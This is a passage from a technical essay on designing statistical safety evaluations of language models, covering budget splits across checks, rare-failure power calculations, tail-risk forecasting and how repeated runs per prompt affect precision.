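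No pilot size is best for every population. Yamin proves that any plan that ever changes the split based on its pilot does worse than an even split for some population in which the two groups are equally variable. Running a pilot to set the split therefore makes sense only if you expect the variances to differ. If the pilot's outcomes don't count towards the final estimate, the pilot also leaves less of the budget for that estimate. When one standard deviation is twice the other, a pilot that uses more than 10% of the budget then gives a less precise estimate than an even split of the whole budget, even if it finds the best split.

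For 1,800 trials and four checks, a pilot of n^(2/3) trials would have 148 trials, or 37 per check, while a pilot of √n trials would have about 11 per check. Neither result was proved for the worst-check objective. The larger figure is the better guide because regret on the weakest check is proportional to the error in its share, not to the square of that error, so regret shrinks only as 1/√m even when no check is almost constant.

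Adding checks also widens the intervals, because more limits must hold at once. With Yamin's intervals and 95% confidence, a pilot can't rule out any variance until it has 41 trials on each of four checks, or 164 in all. With 50 checks, it needs 61 trials on each, or 3,050 in all. A budget that is ample for four checks may therefore be too small to rule out any variance for 50.

Reusing the pilot scores allows a larger pilot. The power-optimal split gives even the easiest of the four checks 200 trials, so the evaluator can run a 100-trial pilot on every check without exceeding any check's share. After a pilot of that size, even if the variance estimate for leakage falls at its 5th percentile, the leakage check still has 84% power under the plug-in rule.

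Simply pooling the two phases introduces a small bias, as Yamin notes for field experiments. If the pilot for an uncommon harm happens to contain few failures, its failure rate and variance are both low. That check then gets fewer new trials, so the pilot has more weight in the pooled failure rate. As a result, the pooled rate is slightly too low on average, which makes the model look safer than it is. The standard solution is to calculate the failure rate for each phase separately and combine the two rates with weights chosen in advance.

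### Choosing between inflation and regret

Surrogate-S and the regret rules both move estimated difficulties closer together, but they differ in what they assume and what they can promise.

| Method | Assumptions about scores | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum share per check | None | No check falls below the chosen share | Doesn't correct moderate errors |
| Surrogate-S | Independent and normal | Not proved when the pilot sets the factors | 3 points of power after an accurate pilot |
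| Ratio rule, limits for normal scores | Independent and normal, with a known maximum variance | Bound on D/A in 66% of pilots in the example | 4 points after an accurate pilot |
| Ratio rule, Yamin's intervals | Independent, between 0 and 1 | Bound on D/A in 95% of pilots | Even split below 41 pilot trials on each of four checks |

The regret rules have a sounder guarantee than Surrogate-S. The evaluator fixes their confidence levels before the pilot, so the limits are valid whatever the pilot shows. Surrogate-S tunes its confidence levels on the pilot, so only simulations support it. But Yang and colleagues ran those simulations on the worst-check objective, while Yamin's simulations test a different objective and the ratio rule has no simulations.

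A guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. With a bound of 2.06 on D/A, power on the weakest check could be as low as 63%. An evaluator who knew the variances would get 88%, if the indices do add up to 225. Yamin's intervals offer more certainty, but with a pilot of 37 trials per check they would leave the split exactly even, with 68% power on leakage.

If the pilot has fewer than about 20 trials per check, I would split the budget evenly unless the design gaps or results from earlier models point clearly to one check as the hardest.

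The ratio rule beat the even split with only ten trials per check, but only one estimate was wrong at a time in those examples. With larger pilots, the ratio rule with limits that assume normally distributed scores looks like the better of the two corrections if the scores are well spread out. When nearly every score is zero, those limits are far too narrow, and if the pilot has no failures, both limits are zero.

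## Pass-or-fail checks and rare failures

In many safety checks, each trial passes or fails, and the evaluator counts the failures. If a failure scores 1 and a pass scores 0, the mean score is the failure rate, p, and the variance is p(1 − p), so the failure rate determines the variance. A small pilot can go more badly wrong on these checks than on any other kind, even though this relationship should make them easier to plan than checks that grade harm on a scale.

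### How a clean pilot starves a check

Suppose a check allows a failure rate of 1% and should catch a model that fails 3% of the time, so the design gap is 0.02. If the model under test has a true failure rate of 3%, a pilot of 30 trials will contain no failures with probability 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. The estimated variance is then zero, which makes the difficulty index zero. The plug-in split therefore allocates no further trials to the check, and the model passes after 30 trials even though it fails at three times the allowed rate.

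If the pilot contains one failure, the estimated variance is 1/30, or 0.033, slightly above the true 0.029. Yamin shows in *When and How to Pilot* that no value between zero and 1/30 is possible, so the check gets either no trials or more than it needs. Suppose it shares 730 main-phase trials with a second check, which tolerates a 10% failure rate and should detect a rate of 15%. Each check needs about 365 trials for 90% power, so an even split is almost ideal. Even if the pilot estimates the second check's variance exactly, the plug-in split gives the first check no trials in 40% of pilots, 453 in 37%, and 554 or more in the rest.

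A larger pilot makes the problem less common. With 100 trials, the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5%. But another 15% of pilots see exactly one failure, which makes the estimated variance about a third of the true value.

Cai and Rafi avoid the worst case by returning to an even split whenever a pilot standard deviation is zero. That works for two groups, but in a set of many checks, a single pilot with no failures would discard everything the evaluator had learned about the others. The rule also does nothing about estimates that are very small but positive. In Yamin's simulations of the job-application case, which used no such rule, the ideal split had 80% power, while plug-in splits averaged 50% with a pilot of 30 and 76.5% with a pilot of 100.

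### Planning from two failure rates

The evaluator can avoid all this by leaving the pilot out of the calculation. A false alarm matters most for a model whose failure rate is exactly at the threshold, and a miss is defined only for models whose failure rate is at least the threshold plus the design gap. The evaluator chose both of these rates before testing, and each has a known variance.

The two variances differ, which the earlier miss formula doesn't allow for. Yang and colleagues assume normally distributed scores whose variance stays the same whatever the mean. On a pass-or-fail check, the variance nearly triples as the failure rate goes from 1% to 3%. The standard formula for this case appears in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook. In the evaluator's notation, with p₁ for the threshold plus the design gap, it is

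**n = [(z√(θ(1 − θ)) + w√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / Δ]²**

where z is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate and w is 1.282 for 90% power. The first term sets the cut-off far enough above the threshold to keep false alarms rare. The second puts p₁ far enough above the cut-off to keep misses rare.

For 1% against 3%, the two standard deviations are 0.0995 and 0.1706. The terms are 0.164 and 0.219. Their sum divided by 0.02 is 19.1, and squaring that gives about 365 trials. Using only one of the variances would give 212 trials with the variance at 1%, or 623 with the variance at 3%.

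To split a budget among several checks, the evaluator picks one power for all the checks, works out how many trials each needs to reach it, and adds up the trials. If the total is over budget, the evaluator lowers the power and tries again. The result is the power-optimal split, because every check ends up with the same miss probability. The same calculation can include graded checks, using their estimated difficulty indices.

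The method also helps with graded checks on which nearly every pilot score is zero. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and have mean μ, their variance can't exceed μ(1 − μ), the variance of a pass-or-fail check with the same mean. A graded check with a threshold of 0.01 and a design gap of 0.02 therefore never needs more trials than its pass-or-fail equivalent, which needs about 365 by this formula. The variance limit may be far too high when most harmful responses are mild, but it never falls to zero.

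### Smoothed and Bayesian estimates

Another common response to a clean pilot is to smooth the estimate by adding a few imaginary trials. Adding one failure and one pass turns 0 failures in 30 trials into 1 in 32, or 3.1%. In Bayesian terms, the imaginary trials are a *prior*, which represents what the evaluator believed before seeing any data. When the pilot contains no failures, the prior supplies nearly all the information about the failure rate.

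The table shows the split of 730 trials under each of four priors after a clean 30-trial pilot on the first check. It again assumes that the pilot estimated the second check's variance correctly, and uses the normal approximation for power.

| Imaginary trials added | Estimated failure rate | Trials for the 1% check | Power, 1% check | Power, 10% check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure, 99 passes | 0.8% | 199 | 76% | 97% |
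| Half a failure, half a pass | 1.6% | 319 | 87% | 93% |
| 1 failure, 1 pass | 3.1% | 436 | 93% | 85% |
| 2 failures, 2 passes | 5.9% | 533 | 96% | 72% |
| None (two-rate formula) | Not needed | 366 | 90% | 90% |

The pilot data are the same in every row, yet the first check's share of the budget ranges from 27% to 73%. An evaluator might reasonably take the first prior from an earlier model that failed 1% of the time, but that prior gives the check the fewest trials. Running fewer trials because an earlier model did well is a mistake, since the check is meant to find out whether the new model is worse.

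Exact confidence limits are a more principled fix. Yamin's version for yes-or-no outcomes finds the variances that could plausibly have produced the observed count. After 30 trials with no failures, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the variance is 0.086, about three times the true value in this example. An evaluator who wants to apply the ratio rule from the previous section to pass-or-fail scores should use these limits instead of the ones for normal scores. But the two-rate formula is simpler and doesn't need confidence limits.

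### Exact binomial power

The formula still relies on a normal approximation, which is rough here because a model at the 1% threshold would average fewer than four failures in 365 trials. The number of failures is also a whole number, so the evaluator can't set a cut-off that gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%.

With 365 trials, the normal test flags a model at 7 failures. By exact binomial calculation, this cut-off has 92% power but a false-alarm rate of 7.6%. Raising it to 8 failures lowers the false-alarm rate to 3.2% and power to 86%. Clinical trials have the same problem. A'Hern (2001), in *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs*, examined a plan to distinguish a 5% response rate from a 20% one with 34 patients. The plan was meant to have 90% power and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, but its true power was 84% and its true false-alarm rate was 3%. The exact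 method needs 38 patients to meet both targets.

| Trials | Failures needed for a flag | False-alarm rate at 1% | Power at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 8 | 3.2% | 86% |
| 390 | 8 | 4.5% | 90% |
| 399 | 8 | 5.0% | 91% |
| 400 | 9 | 2.1% | 85% |
| 415 | 9 | 2.6% | 88% |

The smallest number of trials that works is 390. Going from 399 trials to 400 pushes the false-alarm rate just over 5%, which forces the cut-off up to 9 and keeps power below 90% until the evaluator reaches 431 trials. Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, describe this sawtooth pattern and recommend searching upwards from a small number of trials for the first that gives enough power. The handbook's correction, which adds 1/Δ trials, would take the evaluator from 365 to 415, past the better values to a point where power is below 90%.

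This means rounding each check's share of the budget to a number of trials just below a jump in its cut-off. Once the first check has 399 trials, a few more would be wasted there and could be useful in another check.

A fixed cut-off also saves trials on bad models. Once a check has eight failures, the remaining trials can't reverse the flag, so the evaluator can stop that check without raising the false-alarm rate. A'Hern notes that the expected number of trials is the cut-off divided by the true failure rate. For a model that fails 3% of the time, this is about 267 trials instead of 390, and the rest can be used for other checks.

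### What the pilot is still for

A pilot on a pass-or-fail check is still useful, though not for estimating the variance. It can reveal that a grader marks polite refusals as failures, that half the agent runs crash, or that one trial uses ten times as much of the budget as the evaluator expected. It can also give a first idea of how similar the results of repeated trials on one prompt are, which affects how many trials the check needs.

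The 30 pilot trials can also count towards the total without biasing the result, because the evaluator fixed both the total of 390 and the cut-off of 8 in advance. This holds only if the evaluator doesn't change the prompts or the grader after looking at the pilot. If either has to change, the count must start again.

When a set includes both pass-or-fail and graded checks, the evaluator has to estimate variances only for the graded ones, so most of the pilot budget should go to them.

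### What a clean result establishes

Suppose a check of n trials ends with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is very close to 3/n, an approximation clinicians call the *rule of three*.

The rule has been common in medicine for decades. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety practice, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that no trial participant had. The 3 is specific to 95% confidence, and at 99% it becomes 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the exact expression partly because it works at any confidence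 level.

Thirty pilot trials without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 10%, ten times the threshold in the example. This bound is an upper limit and a poor estimate of the actual rate. According to the drug-safety review, reading it as a frequency can make a side effect that nobody has seen look more common than it is. The bound may also be too low if the test overlooked failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked when they report "no events". For an AI check, this means asking how often the grader misses a harmful response.

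Kaur uses the same arithmetic to plan how many trials to run. *False certification* occurs when a model with an unacceptable failure rate produces a clean result. Keeping its probability below 5% requires 299 clean trials for a harm that occurs in 1% of trials, and 2,995 for a harm that occurs in 0.1%. Kaur finds that seven of eight well-known safety test suites are large enough for the 1% case, but none is large enough for the 0.1% case.

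Certifying a model only after a run with no failures amounts to a test with the reversed null hypothesis, and it often rejects models whose failure rate is below the tolerated 1%. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials completes 299 trials without a failure only 74% of the time. One that fails once in 200, half the tolerated rate, does so 22% of the time. An evaluator who runs 390 trials and flags a model at 8 or more failures is much less likely to reject an acceptable model near the threshold, but a pass means less because it doesn't rule out a rate somewhat above 1%.

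### The evidential ceiling

Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Take two hypotheses, that the failure rate is p and that it is only half of p. A clean result is likelier under the second, by a factor that grows with the number of trials. The largest such factor that an affordable test can produce is its *evidential ceiling*. If a clean result has to cut the odds of the higher rate to a fraction τ of what they were, the evaluator needs roughly

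**n = −2 ln τ / p**

trials. With at most 100,000 trials and τ = 0.5, meaning that the clean result only has to halve the odds, the formula gives a boundary at p = 1.4 in 100,000. No clean result within that budget can meet even this standard for a rarer harm.

Halving the odds is a weak standard for a dangerous capability. Kaur derives τ from the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, τ should be 0.01. The boundary for 100,000 trials then rises to about 9 in 100,000. For the evaluator with 1,800 trials, the boundary is about 0.08% under the weak standard and 0.5% under the strict one, even if all the trials go to a single check.

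When a test of 520 prompts is used to decide whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, a single failure is evidence for the *lower* rate, because a model with the higher rate would typically fail about five times. A single failure is more informative than no failures only for harms rarer than about 1 in 750. If the test is meant to find out whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, one reproducible failure nearly settles the question, whereas no number of clean trials can.

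### Checks that no split can rescue

The next table compares three goals for a check as its failure rate falls. The last column uses the two-rate formula, with the threshold set at that rate and a model that fails three times as often.

| Failure rate | Clean trials for 5% false certification | Clean trials for τ = 0.01 | Trials for 90% power against three times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 915 | 365 |
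| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 | 3,726 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 | about 37,300 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 921,028 | about 373,000 |

A harm that is half as common takes about twice as many trials to test for, whatever the goal. An evaluator who used 1,800 trials on a single check could detect a rate three times the threshold if the threshold were about 0.2%. If it were 0.1%, even all 1,800 trials would not give the check 90% power, so the evaluator should drop it before dividing the trials, like the manipulation check in the earlier example.

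Harms this rare can still matter a great deal. A harm with a one-in-a-million chance per query would occur about once a day in a service that handles a million queries daily (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

The easiest remedy is to count a more common event. Kaur's boundary depends on the failure rate under a given scoring rule, so a stricter grader that also counts borderline responses as failures can move a check back into the feasible range. The threshold then has to change too, because a 1% rate of borderline responses is less serious than a 1% rate of dangerous ones.

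Redesigning the test to separate safe models from unsafe ones, as suggested earlier for the manipulation check, works only if the new procedure can draw out the harm. Kaur tests this with a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. If the procedure rarely succeeds against the reference model, its failure against a new model is little evidence that the new model is safe. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, and counting it as 100 would greatly overstate the evidence.

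Where neither remedy works, Kaur wants developers to say so in their reports and name the other evidence they rely on.

### Making rare responses more common

With access to a model's weights, an evaluator can also use *importance sampling*, which changes how often the harm occurs during testing and corrects for the change afterwards. Angell and colleagues shift the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, collect responses from this altered model, and divide the weight of each response by how many times as likely it is from the altered model as from the original. A harmful response that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model counts as one thousandth of a failure.

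They report estimates of probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no failures 95% of the time. Overall, importance sampling matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. That reduction would divide the check's difficulty index by 10 to 20, which could bring a check that was too difficult to measure back into the budget split. Nobody has tested that use. The evidence is also weakest for the rarest failures, where the method would help most, because the brute-force estimates used 10,000 samples per query and so contained only about one failure at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

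Other methods avoid using an altered model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They pause partway through the responses and shift the remaining budget towards the unfinished ones that look most likely to end in the rare event. They use the model's internal representations to identify these, so an outside tester with ordinary access couldn't use this method either. Importance sampling can also search over prompts instead of responses, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this often finds no prompts that trigger the rarest behaviours. The resulting estimate is zero, as it is after a clean pilot.

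### Why a few prompts can carry most of the risk

So far we have assumed that every prompt in a check has the same failure rate. Suppose instead that one prompt in 1,000 makes the model fail half the time and the others never do. The overall failure rate is then 0.05%. A check on 300 randomly chosen prompts has a 74% chance of including no risky prompts, and repeating the same 300 prompts wouldn't change that.

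Real models show such large differences. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully to one request for ways to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when a rewording asked how such beliefs could be spread "most potently".

The opposite pattern also occurs, with small risks spread over many prompts. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests with no trick added when the researchers took its most predictable response to each. After 10,000 samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful response. Llama also looked safer than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B until the researchers had drawn about 1,000 samples per request.

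### Forecasting the worst prompt

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences between prompts to predict failures that an evaluation is too small to reveal. It starts from each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single response to that prompt shows the harmful behaviour. This probability can be above zero even when every sampled response was harmless. The forecast has four steps.

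1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of each prompt in the evaluation.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one prompt in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes how the highest values in a large sample become rarer as they increase. Jones and colleagues tested it on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

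The forecasts were also tested on an allocation problem. A tester with a fixed budget wants to find the most effective prompt and can have either Anthropic's newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or its Claude 3.5 Haiku write the prompts. Sonnet's prompts cost 10 to 100 times as much. After seeing 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model, the tester has to commit the whole budget to one of them. Across 223 settings, the forecast picked the better model 63% of the time, while always picking the more frequent winner would have been right 54% of the time. When the two options differed more than a hundredfold, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

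That is a modest gain from a small pilot, and it is largest where a mistake would matter most. The result doesn't carry over directly to dividing a budget among checks, because the tester here chooses a single option and looks for one bad prompt. But it suggests that scores more detailed than pass or fail can help testers allocate a budget when every option would show zero failures.

The scores are hard to obtain, which limits their use. Most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which takes a single calculation per prompt but requires access to the model's output probabilities. When Jones and colleagues measured elicitation probabilities by sampling, they drew at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts. An evaluator with 1,800 trials could cover at most 18 prompts that way. Importance sampling would help, and Angell and colleagues used it to forecast the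 worst case for unseen requests with good results. However, their test was fairly easy because they split the reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request appeared on both sides of the split.

### When the forecast is too low

A follow-up paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), found a more serious weakness. It applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

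They trace the error to three sources. Random noise in the highest scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. If the true relationship curves, a straight-line forecast can be too high or too low. The third source, and the dangerous one, is a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation set doesn't contain. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, however well it fits them. In one of their experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. At that rate, an evaluation set of 44 prompts contains no such attack 87% of the time, while a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one.

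Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model until its worst failures follow the line. In a game where the model had to protect a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made the model safer. A developer could do this, but an outside evaluator can't retrain the model under test. The largest models in the experiments had 8 billion parameters, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of real safety.

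An evaluator has more control over the choice of prompts. If a kind of prompt makes up 0.32% of traffic, the rule of three gives about 935 randomly chosen prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one. An evaluator needs far fewer prompts if they list the known kinds of attack, take some prompts from each, and weight the results by how common each kind is in real use. Existing benchmarks are a weak substitute for such a list. Kaur compared two popular ones with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries were mostly ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

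## Prompts, repeated trials and graders

The earlier sections use a single number, σ², for all the noise in a check. That noise has at least three sources: some prompts draw out more harm than others, the model answers the same prompt differently from run to run, and a grader may give the same answer different scores. More prompts, more runs and more gradings each reduce a different part of the noise, so a check's precision depends on how the evaluator divides the trials among them as well as on the total number of trials.

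### The variance of an average over prompts

Suppose a check uses M prompts and runs each one R times. Each prompt has an expected score, the average it would approach over endless runs. The *between-prompt variance*, σ_b², measures how much these expected scores differ between prompts. The *within-prompt variance*, σ_w², measures how much a prompt's individual scores vary around its expected score. One trial on a randomly chosen prompt has variance σ_b² + σ_w², which is the σ² of the earlier sections.

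In the check's average, luck in the choice of prompts averages out over only M prompts, while luck in the runs averages out over all M × R trials:

**variance of the average = σ_b²/M + σ_w²/(M × R)**

Extra runs shrink only the second term. If ρ is the share of σ² that lies between prompts, the same variance equals σ²/(M × R) times the *design effect*, 1 + (R − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would give the same variance. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), which describes a way to fine-tune language models, uses this formula to justify scoring one response per prompt when prompts are free.

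In the four-check example, harmful compliance has a σ² of 0.16. Suppose 0.04 of this lies between prompts and 0.12 within them, so that ρ is 0.25. Assuming a new prompt for every trial, the power-optimal split gave the check 512 trials and 88% power. If the evaluator instead runs 64 prompts eight times each, the design effect is 2.75, so the 512 trials give only as much information as 186 independent ones, and power falls to 52%. An evaluator who calculates the cut-off as if all 512 trials were independent will raise false alarms 16% of the time instead of 5%.

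The difficulty index should include the design effect. With eight runs per prompt, this raises the index for harmful compliance from 64 to 176. If the other checks use a new prompt for every trial, the best split of 1,800 trials then gives 75% power on every check. Pass-or-fail checks need the same correction because their binomial variance applies to independent trials.

### The best number of repeats

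New prompts would always be better than repeats if they cost nothing. But someone may have to write each prompt, check it and build a simulated environment for an agent to work in. Let c_p be the cost of a new prompt and c_t the cost of one trial. A budget B pays for B/(c_p + R × c_t) prompts, so the variance of the average is

**(c_p + R × c_t) × (σ_b² + σ_w²/R) / B**

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on R. One, R × c_t × σ_b², grows with the number of repeats, and the other, c_p × σ_w²/R, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

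**best R = √(c_p × σ_w² / (c_t × σ_b²))**

Suppose a new prompt for harmful compliance costs 12 times as much as a trial. The formula gives √(12 × 0.12/0.04) = √36 = 6 repeats per prompt. The table shows what a budget worth 1,800 trials would buy.

| Runs per prompt | Prompts | Trials | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 138 | 0.034 | 43% |
| 3 | 120 | 360 | 0.026 | 61% |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 0.024 | 65% |
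| 12 | 75 | 900 | 0.026 | 61% |
| 20 | 56 | 1,120 | 0.029 | 54% |

Halving or doubling the best number of runs per prompt lowers power by only four percentage points, so a rough estimate of the two variances is enough. A single run per prompt does much worse here, because the evaluator pays for expensive prompts and learns little from each.

### How repeats mislead a pilot

Repeating a few prompts many times, which is tempting in a pilot when few are ready, gives less precision than spreading the same number of trials over more prompts. Suppose a quarter of the variance is between prompts. If the evaluator runs five prompts 20 times each, the design effect is 5.75, and the 100 trials give about as much precision as 17 independent trials. Fifty prompts run twice each would give as much precision as 80.

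The five-prompt pilot still gets the total variance about right on average (0.152 instead of 0.16). But the between-prompt part of that estimate can vary widely because it comes from only five prompts. If the prompts' averages are normally distributed, the estimate of σ_b² lies between about 0.002 and 0.10 in 90% of pilots when the true value is 0.04. The formula for repeats would then give anything from 4 to 26 runs per prompt. The inflation factors and confidence limits from earlier sections are also wrong, because they treat the pilot as 100 independent scores.

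To separate the two variances, the evaluator needs at least two runs on each of many prompts. The average of the sample variances within each prompt estimates σ_w². To estimate σ_b², the evaluator takes the variance of the prompt averages and subtracts σ_w²/R, because those averages also vary by chance from run to run. Without the subtraction, the estimate of σ_b² in the example would average 0.10 with two runs per prompt, two and a half times the true value.

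In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), the uncorrected estimate of the variance between questions was typically off by 70% for a comparison of two models with five answers to each question, even with 2,000 questions. Adding questions doesn't help, since the same bias affects every one of them. The corrected estimate, however, can be negative in a small pilot. Treating a negative estimate as zero would lead the evaluator to put every trial on a single prompt, so a cautious evaluator would assume some minimum positive value instead.

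### A population of prompts or a fixed list

Between-prompt variance matters when the check's result is meant to apply to prompts that the evaluator didn't run. If the result is meant to cover only a fixed list of prompts, and the evaluator runs them all, the choice of prompts adds no sampling error. The first term of the variance then drops out, leaving σ_w²/(M × R).

The same data can therefore support a narrow claim much better than a broad one. With 100 prompts run six times each, the standard error is 0.024 for harmful compliance in general but only 0.014 for those 100 prompts. Power is 65% for the general claim and 97% for the narrow one. In an intermediate case, the evaluator samples prompts from a finite list. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that the between-prompt term is then multiplied by the fraction of the list left out. Running 100 prompts from a list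 of 150 leaves out a third, so a third of the term remains.

A fixed list makes sense when a regulator has named the requests a model must refuse, or when a developer wants to know whether known attacks still work after a fix. Wang compares such cases to a driving theory test with published questions. Most release decisions concern what users will send, so they call for the wider standard error, which developers don't always report. Messing (2026) reports in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that OpenAI based the intervals in its GPT-5 system card on repeated attempts at the same problems, and warned that this could make them too narrow.

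### How much of the variance lies between prompts

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both variances on a coding benchmark. The study ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, under each of two versions of the instructions, for 15,840 runs in all. About 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. Differences between problems accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance, depending on the model, with a median of 74%. Treating all runs as independent made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be for claims about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for claims about those 99.

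They also calculate that repetition can reduce the variance by at most a factor of 1 + σ_w²/σ_b², because even with unlimited runs the variance only falls to σ_b²/M. For the median model this factor was 1.34, which would narrow a confidence interval by 14%. The main reason they give for a second or third run is to make it possible to measure the two variances.

Wang seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Using millions of answers from more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang separates *prediction noise* (variation among a model's answers to the same question) from *data noise* (variation from the choice of questions). Prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, where each model answered each of 500 mathematics problems about 1,000 times, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing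 two models question by question and averaging over many answers cut the standard error of the difference between their scores from 6 percentage points to between 1 and 2.

The two studies address different problems. Wang measures the difference between two models on the same questions. Similar models find the same questions hard, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels when their scores are subtracted. A safety check compares one model with a fixed threshold, so this variation does not cancel. Wang's statistical model of question difficulty, which fits the data well, implies that half of a single model's variance comes from differences between questions, which repeats don't reduce. Repeats are therefore more useful for checking whether a new model is worse than its predecessor than for checking whether it is acceptable.

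*Temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also changes the balance between data noise and prediction noise. On another coding test, Wang found that data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise dominated at 0.8, while total noise stayed about the same. Zhou, Wen and colleagues used 0.3, which helps explain their high figures.

Most of the variance in newer tests of agents also lies between tasks. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) measures how often attacks succeed against coding agents. Attacks compromised the agent in 46% of cases when each case was run once, and at least once in 55% of cases when each was run four times. If every case had carried the same 46% risk, the four-run figure would have been 91%. The rise from one run to two (46% to 51%) implies that about 80% of the variance lies between cases, although some of that reflects differences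 between the models tested. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents judged whether simulated data contained a pattern. Variation between runs on the same data made up 26% of the variance for the model Opus, 41% for Sol and 46% for Terra.

| Evidence | Share of variance between prompts | Independent trials that five runs on one prompt are worth |
|---|---|---|
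| Invented example above | 25% | 2.5 |
| Wang's model of question difficulty | 50% | 1.7 |
| *Evaluating LLM Research Agents* | 54% to 74% | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Zhou, Wen and colleagues | 59% to 95% | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| *V³AST-Bench* | about 80% | 1.2 |

The example assumed that a quarter of the variance lies between prompts, and that share therefore looks low. If it were three quarters, the best number of repeats per prompt at the same costs would be two instead of six.

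### Refusals that change from run to run

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) is the most detailed study of repeated safety trials. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models, each at four temperatures and with five random seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices). Another language model then labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely next word, 7.8% of requests still received more than one label across the five seeds. At temperature 1.0, 19.4% did.

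For one of the models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also compared single trials with the most common label over all 20 runs and found that they agreed 92.5% of the time. When Larsen held the temperature fixed and used the most common label over five seeds, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at 1.0.

Larsen concludes that evaluators should run each prompt at least three times. This is sound advice for deciding whether a model refuses a particular request, but not for estimating a mean when more prompts are available, because wrong labels in opposite directions partly cancel in the average. If half the variance lies between prompts, 292 prompts run three times give an average with twice the variance of 876 prompts run once. The share of requests with mixed labels is also a poor guide to σ_w², since it rises with every extra run and counts a request with one odd label the same as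 one whose labels are evenly split.

Instability varied widely by topic. For Llama, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. An evaluator shouldn't assume that the number of repeats suited to one test will suit another.

These figures may not fully apply to current frontier models, for several reasons. Larsen's four models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the requests were direct, with no attempt to trick the model. Some commercial models don't let users set the temperature. Agents take many steps, and a small difference early in a task can change all the later steps.

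Measurements on newer models are fewer and less detailed. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect the limits of their authority, tested five open-weight models five times each, for 27,000 runs in total. The pass rate from one repetition differed from the five-repetition average by 3.0 percentage points on average, and the choice of scenarios caused more uncertainty than that. In a smaller test of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, all five repetitions agreed on 12 of 15 pairs of scenarios. With only 15 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 93%.

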